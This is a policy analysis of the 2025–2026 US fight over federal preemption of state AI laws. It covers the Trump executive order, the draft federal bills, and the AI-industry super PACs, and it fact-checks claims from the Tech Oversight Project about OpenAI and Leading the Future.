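The free-speech question is less settled. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but that ruling may not extend to general chatbots, which also help with homework and answer questions about politics. A month earlier, the judge in Garcia's case had declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was protected speech. Haworth's group defends a California social media bill by arguing that it regulates product design, not speech. That distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose product is words. Although a ban on posing as a human concerns design, a ban on promoting eating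 disorders concerns harmful content.

### Why an executive order cannot cancel state law

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so if Congress passes a valid statute overriding state AI rules, judges must apply it. A president cannot override state law alone, because an executive order instructs federal agencies. The president can use one to direct government lawyers to sue a state, or to direct a department to attach conditions to grants if Congress has given the department that power. The state law stays in force until a court blocks it, the state repeals it or Congress overrides it.

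Republicans first tried to use Congress to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senate negotiators then offered a shorter ban with a partial exemption for child-safety laws. On 30 June Haworth said the deal "all but ensures kids will not be protected online" (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

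By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress. Haworth said that nothing had changed since the Senate vote "except that more people have been scammed and more kids are dead". She accused House Republicans of using a weak version of the Kids Online Safety Act to win support for a permanent ban. Congress passed the defense bill without a ban.

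On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome, and it directed his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state rules.

### Haworth's "death panel" claim

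Haworth had attacked the order before Trump signed it. On 20 November, responding to a leaked draft, she said in a statement from the Tech Oversight Project (2025) that it could set up a "taxpayer-funded death panel" with the power to decide "whether kids live or die" by deciding which state laws applied.

Haworth's prediction was wrong about the panel's power, because government lawyers can challenge a law but a judge decides whether it stands. The signed order also told Trump's advisers not to propose preempting state child-safety laws, but this exemption applies only to the proposal to Congress, not to the task force or the conditions on funding. Haworth therefore had some reason to worry that state chatbot laws were at risk, but not to make the prediction she did.

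The task force's first case concerned a different subject. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and that the court blocked enforcement three days later. State lawmakers then moved to replace the act with a narrower one.

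The administration has also influenced states without suing them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Utah Republican legislator's bill on the most advanced AI models died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter. The bill would have required developers to publish child-protection plans, but the White House opposed it despite the exemption in the executive order.

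When Trump signed the order, Haworth predicted in a Tech Oversight Project (2025) statement that Democratic states would "keep leading on AI policy" while Republican ones fell behind. Events in New York, California and Utah have matched her prediction so far, but Colorado, which Democrats govern, retreated.

### Whether preemption would leave a gap

Haworth's main argument, which does not depend on the death panel, is that states have protections with "no federal equivalent", so removing them would leave companies with fewer duties and families with fewer remedies. Congress has passed no law on companion chatbots comparable to New York's or California's, so she is right about those. But she is wrong about her other example, AI-generated sexual images of children. Federal law already bans many of them, and the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without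 consent.

Whether preemption leaves a gap also depends on what Congress offers in return. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the draft would have required leading developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two independent audits a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years.

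Haworth said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A federal floor sets minimum protections that states may exceed, as the GUARD Act would, while a ceiling stops them from going further. She also said that the draft traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". This was inaccurate, because the audits and penalties were new federal duties. However, they were aimed at severe risks from advanced models and would not have replaced a rule on companion chatbots.

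Her stronger objection was to the words "model development". The Tech Oversight Project's newsletter *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record* warned that companies could use the phrase to challenge chatbot rules. New York regulates how chatbots may behave with children, and a developer might have to change a model's training to comply. The developer could then argue that the state was regulating development. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said it preserved states' ability to protect children. But judges would have had to decide where development ended, so state chatbot rules would have been at risk even if the sponsors meant to preserve them.

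Exempting ordinary state laws might not remove the uncertainty. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds little agreement among experts on the meaning of "generally applicable", a common phrase in such exemptions. A consumer protection law like those behind the eight states' suit against OpenAI would probably qualify because, unlike New York's chatbot law, it does not single out AI.

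### The case for one national standard

Trump has called for a single federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by AI investors and executives, also campaigns for a single standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Houchin cited competition with China and said that fifty sets of rules would make it harder for American companies to innovate. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety alone, according to Ambrose.

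The argument is strongest for rules on training. A company trains a large model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set policy for the whole country, including people who have no vote there. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because a company can switch off a feature for users in one state or below a certain age. A company can also comply with both New York's feature bans and California's audit requirements, since they don't conflict. It is too early to measure how state rules affect competitiveness, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have remained industry leaders while based in California, one of the most active states in regulating AI.

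The patchwork of state laws is also a problem for Haworth's antitrust argument, because Google and OpenAI can more easily afford lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules than a new competitor can. A strong federal standard might help the small companies she wants to protect, as long as it wasn't simply the one the largest companies prefer.

Opposition to preemption extends beyond Haworth's usual allies. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has called it "a subsidy of Big Tech". On 21 May, the Tech Oversight Project led a letter to Trahan signed by more than 40 organizations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Future of Life Institute. The letter asked her to abandon the talks with Obernolte and offered to help write a federal baseline that left state laws in place (Tech Oversight Project, 2026).

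### The polls in Obernolte's and Trahan's districts

The Tech Oversight Project also commissioned Public Policy Polling to survey both representatives' districts before the draft came out, and published both results on the day the draft was released. The firm questioned 866 likely primary voters in Obernolte's district on 14 and 15 May and 637 likely voters in Trahan's on 19 and 20 May. The margins of error were 3.3 and 3.9 percentage points.

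The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56 percent of respondents in Obernolte's district wanted Congress to keep California's laws on the most dangerous AI harms, and 58 percent opposed weakening the state's protections for children. Fifty-five percent of that sample had voted for Trump in 2024. In Trahan's district, 63 percent opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk and 71 percent opposed weakening Massachusetts chatbot laws.

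The wording of the questions made these answers likely. Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) gives the full text used in Obernolte's district. The firm told voters that his legislation would "weaken or water down" laws protecting people from harms including "massive loss to human life" and biological weapons. It then asked whether Congress should weaken those laws or keep them. The question on children listed suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis and addiction. Neither question mentioned new federal safety rules or the case for a national standard. Even so, at least a quarter of voters answered "not sure" to each question.

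Like the group's data center poll, these surveys tested a message. They could not show what voters thought of the bill, because nobody outside the negotiations could read it yet. Other polling supports the broader point that voters want AI regulated. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* reports that 82 percent of voters in a statewide survey thought unregulated AI was likely to create serious risks. The survey was sponsored by Anthropic, which has its own interest in how governments regulate AI.

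### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, which kept mandatory safety frameworks and independent checks on advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, wrote in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill was better than the June draft but still needed "critical changes". Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

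By early December the main proposals had moved toward Haworth's position on state authority. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three had become law, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, but Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards.

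It is unclear whether Haworth has responded to Trahan's revision. The revision meets the main demand of the May letter by letting states keep their stronger laws, but without binding standards it would do little for children in states that have no such laws.

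## Whether OpenAI answers for its president's political spending

The dispute over state AI laws carried over into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants federal law to override state AI rules, spent millions of dollars on races for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave the group $25 million. Haworth holds OpenAI responsible for the group, but OpenAI says it has no connection to the group.

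### Who runs Leading the Future and what it wants

A super PAC may take unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on ads for or against candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Many super PACs work alongside a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can keep its donors secret as long as election work is not its main activity.

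Leading the Future has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists the group's first backers as Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. The group's leaders are Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Leading the Future copied the approach Fairshake took in 2024, when it spent heavily to reward its friends in both parties and punish its critics.

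Like Representative Houchin, the group says that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. Vlasto called for a "broad, national, consistent framework" in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). He denied opposing state laws and cited his group's support for New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans. But the group backed that law only after Governor Hochul weakened its penalties and reporting rules.

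### Haworth's argument that the group does OpenAI's bidding

On 1 June 2026 OpenAI said that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity. In OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company added that it had never given to a super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations." Haworth's reply, published by the Tech Oversight Project, amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

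- OpenAI's political strategist, Chris Lehane, conceived the group.
- OpenAI's president launched and funded it.
- It works against candidates who would pass strong AI safety laws, which OpenAI also opposes.
- It therefore does the company's bidding.

The first premise is partly right. Lehane helped create Leading the Future, but nothing public shows that it was his idea. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane, Brockman and an Andreessen Horowitz executive took part in the early conversations, and a WIRED report that Lehane "helped set up" the group. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy believe he also chose Vlasto to help lead it, and that neither OpenAI nor the group denied this. OpenAI says that Lehane was consulted at the start and has no current involvement.

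Brockman helped launch and fund it, though Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave twice as much. He says his gift was personal, but he weakened that defense in February when he told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission.

The third premise was truer in 2025, when OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In spring 2026 OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, after dropping its support for a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest funder, had opposed both. This change undercuts Haworth's premise but partly supports her conclusion, because the network sided with OpenAI against that group on these two laws. However, endorsing a bill that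 has already passed requires little sacrifice, and Leading the Future kept funding candidates who opposed strict regulation.

The most direct evidence that OpenAI had influence comes from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. He told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his work and "OpenAI is just one of them." He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto rather than with him. Leading the Future responded that it had never received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he named OpenAI, and funders can have a say without having control.

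Brockman's donation was legally personal, and for most of the group's first year it also served an interest he shared with OpenAI. Neither fact shows that OpenAI picked the group's targets or approved its ads, which is what "bidding" implies. Haworth could more easily defend the weaker claim that OpenAI should answer for the group, even without giving it orders, because the company's chief lobbyist helped set it up and the company's president paid for much of it. The distinction may not have mattered much in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, said that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants.

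### One third or less than a fifth

Haworth's group says that the Brockmans gave $25 million of the $75 million Leading the Future had raised, or one third. But in April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The couple's $25 million is less than 18 percent of that total.

The two totals count different things. The smaller one matches the donations the super PACs had disclosed to the FEC, which were about $50 million by early 2026 and another $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, in the first quarter. The larger figure is the network's own and includes affiliates that do not have to name their donors. It is unclear whether it also counts pledges, such as a second $25 million the Brockmans had promised. One third is therefore a fair description of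 the disclosed money, but not of everything the network says it raised.

In October, Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* that the group had received $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders and $25 million from the Brockmans, so the proportions among the largest donors had not changed.

### Alex Bores and the letter to Democrats

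Haworth's campaign against Leading the Future began on 17 November 2025, when the group named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which the Tech Oversight Project supported. Haworth called the attacks on him "a badge of honor" and proof that voters could trust him (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that Bores thought the early announcement was meant to scare other legislators. Leading the Future's ads attacked him over immigration enforcement because he had once worked for Palantir, an ICE contractor co-founded by Lonsdale, one of the group's funders.

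Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favor AI regulation spent $19 million supporting him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Most of that support came from Public First, a rival network with ties to Anthropic. The result does not show that the attacks worked, since Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in help from former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

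On 15 April, two months before that vote, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations had asked Democratic members of Congress to reject the group's endorsement. The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) names five of them: Representatives Clarke, Gottheimer, Gomez, Liccardo and Subramanyam. The letter appealed to party loyalty as much as to AI policy, describing the group's money as coming from "Donald Trump's biggest backers." Haworth said the same day that the group's "sole mission" was to pass "universally hated" federal preemption (The Tech Oversight Project, 2026). She also said in that statement that voters favored state AI laws by two to one, which is a large majority but not universal agreement.

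Not all the members she addressed were clearly for or against regulation. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Public First's nonprofit ran ads praising Josh Gottheimer and urging him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." He won re-election in November. By September about 100 Democratic campaign workers had signed their own letter asking the party to refuse Leading the Future's money.

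### Build American AI's paid influencers

In May WIRED reported that marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to American families. Two of the influencers labeled their posts as ads but did not name the sponsor. Haworth said that running ads "without disclosing the source speaks volumes about Big Tech's disdain for everyday people" (The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network*, 2026).

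Haworth was right to criticize the secrecy, because a viewer who knows that a post is an ad still can't judge it properly without knowing who paid for it. Her group's headline was less careful, naming OpenAI as a funder of the network when the public record showed only a gift from the company's president. OpenAI says that neither it nor the Brockmans gave anything to Build American AI.

In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind a group of anonymous accounts on X. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project, Haworth's partner on The OpenAI Files, had exposed the accounts. One posed as an extreme opponent of AI and used violent language. Days earlier, OpenAI had said that groups campaigning on AI should not use "tactics like astroturfing", which means disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement.

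### Brockman's withdrawal

On 30 September 2026 The New York Times reported that the Brockmans would not give the second $25 million. Brockman had already told OpenAI's staff on Slack in June that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that Leading the Future had become such a distraction, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The group had expected the money in the first quarter but never received it.

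Most of the available evidence points to pressure from inside the company. Employees confronted Lehane about the group in May, and in July some of them pooled more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to oppose it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff. Guardrails Alliance says pressure came from outside as well. Haworth's campaign may have added to it, but no public evidence links her to Brockman's decision. Brockman's wording left room for him to give again.

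### What "The AI Election" counted

*The AI Election* (2026), which Haworth's Tech Oversight Project published a few days before the midterms, found "tech accountability" messages in campaign ads for 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Researchers searched the captions of television and radio ads from 1 July to 30 October for terms such as "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," and reviewed each match. They also looked through Meta's and Google's public libraries of political ads.

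The researchers found such ads from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones, a ratio of more than four to one. The messages appeared in 86 percent of Senate races rated toss-ups and in every toss-up race for governor. The researchers acknowledge that they missed some stations and all streaming television, and argue that an undercount only strengthens their results, which is true of the total but not of the ratio between the parties. They gave priority in the digital libraries to candidates and to groups such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly support Democrats, so they may have missed more Republican ads than Democratic ones.

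The study also says that Democrats and their allies ran two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Comparing that figure with the 2026 count exaggerates the change, because the 2026 count includes ads about data centers, surveillance and online safety that need not mention Big Tech.

These figures don't show that the messages won votes. Campaigns advertise most in close races, so a popular theme will appear in many of them whether or not it persuades anyone, and both winners and losers may use it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show the ads to randomly chosen voters and compare them with similar voters who had not seen them. According to the study, campaigns test messages before paying to air them. This suggests that the theme did well in private polling, but such tests can't show how much it mattered on election day. In a Blue Rose Research survey reported in June,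 AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

The ballot measures on data centers are better evidence of what voters wanted, because people voted on the question itself. Voters opposed the centers in 40 of 41 cases. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reports that anger over data centers helped shape key races.

The study is openly Democratic. Written before election day, it warns the party not to "squander our victory" and says that a retreat "will cost us in 2028." It advises the party on how to win, which makes it harder for Haworth to present the same campaign to Republicans as a neutral defense of the public.

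### How the super PACs did

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting for theirs, according to CNBC. Public First had won every primary it entered except Bores's. These records are a poor measure of the money's influence, because AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

The general election went worse. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost. But Democrats took control of Congress that night, and many of those Republicans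 would probably have lost anyway.

Leading the Future also avoided most close contests. It spent only about $10 million on the general election, mainly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count published two days after the election, though post-election filings may raise that total.

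### Public First and the question of consistency

Haworth says a few technology executives are using their money to "drown out the voice of the American people." In the Bores race, the groups that favored regulation outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in that network, in February 2026, and its gifts had reached at least $40 million by October. It barred the group from using the first $20 million to influence federal elections. That restriction limits the comparison with Brockman's gift, but money for public education can free other donations for campaigning. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders can't trace who paid for its election work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a close parallel to Brockman. He personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which could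 spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

If an executive's donation makes a super PAC the agent of his company, as Haworth argues about OpenAI, the same applies to Anthropic. The link is even clearer for Anthropic, because the company itself funds the affiliated nonprofit. But Anthropic announced its gifts in its own name, which makes it easier for the public to hold it to account.

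Haworth does not appear to have commented publicly on Public First's spending. She does not treat Anthropic as an ally, and in June she listed it with OpenAI, Meta and Google among the "Big Tech companies" that would gain power from the federal bill she opposed (The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*). She could argue that one network defends state laws while the other wants to override them. That would justify preferring Public First's policies but would not answer her own objections to corporate money and hidden donors.
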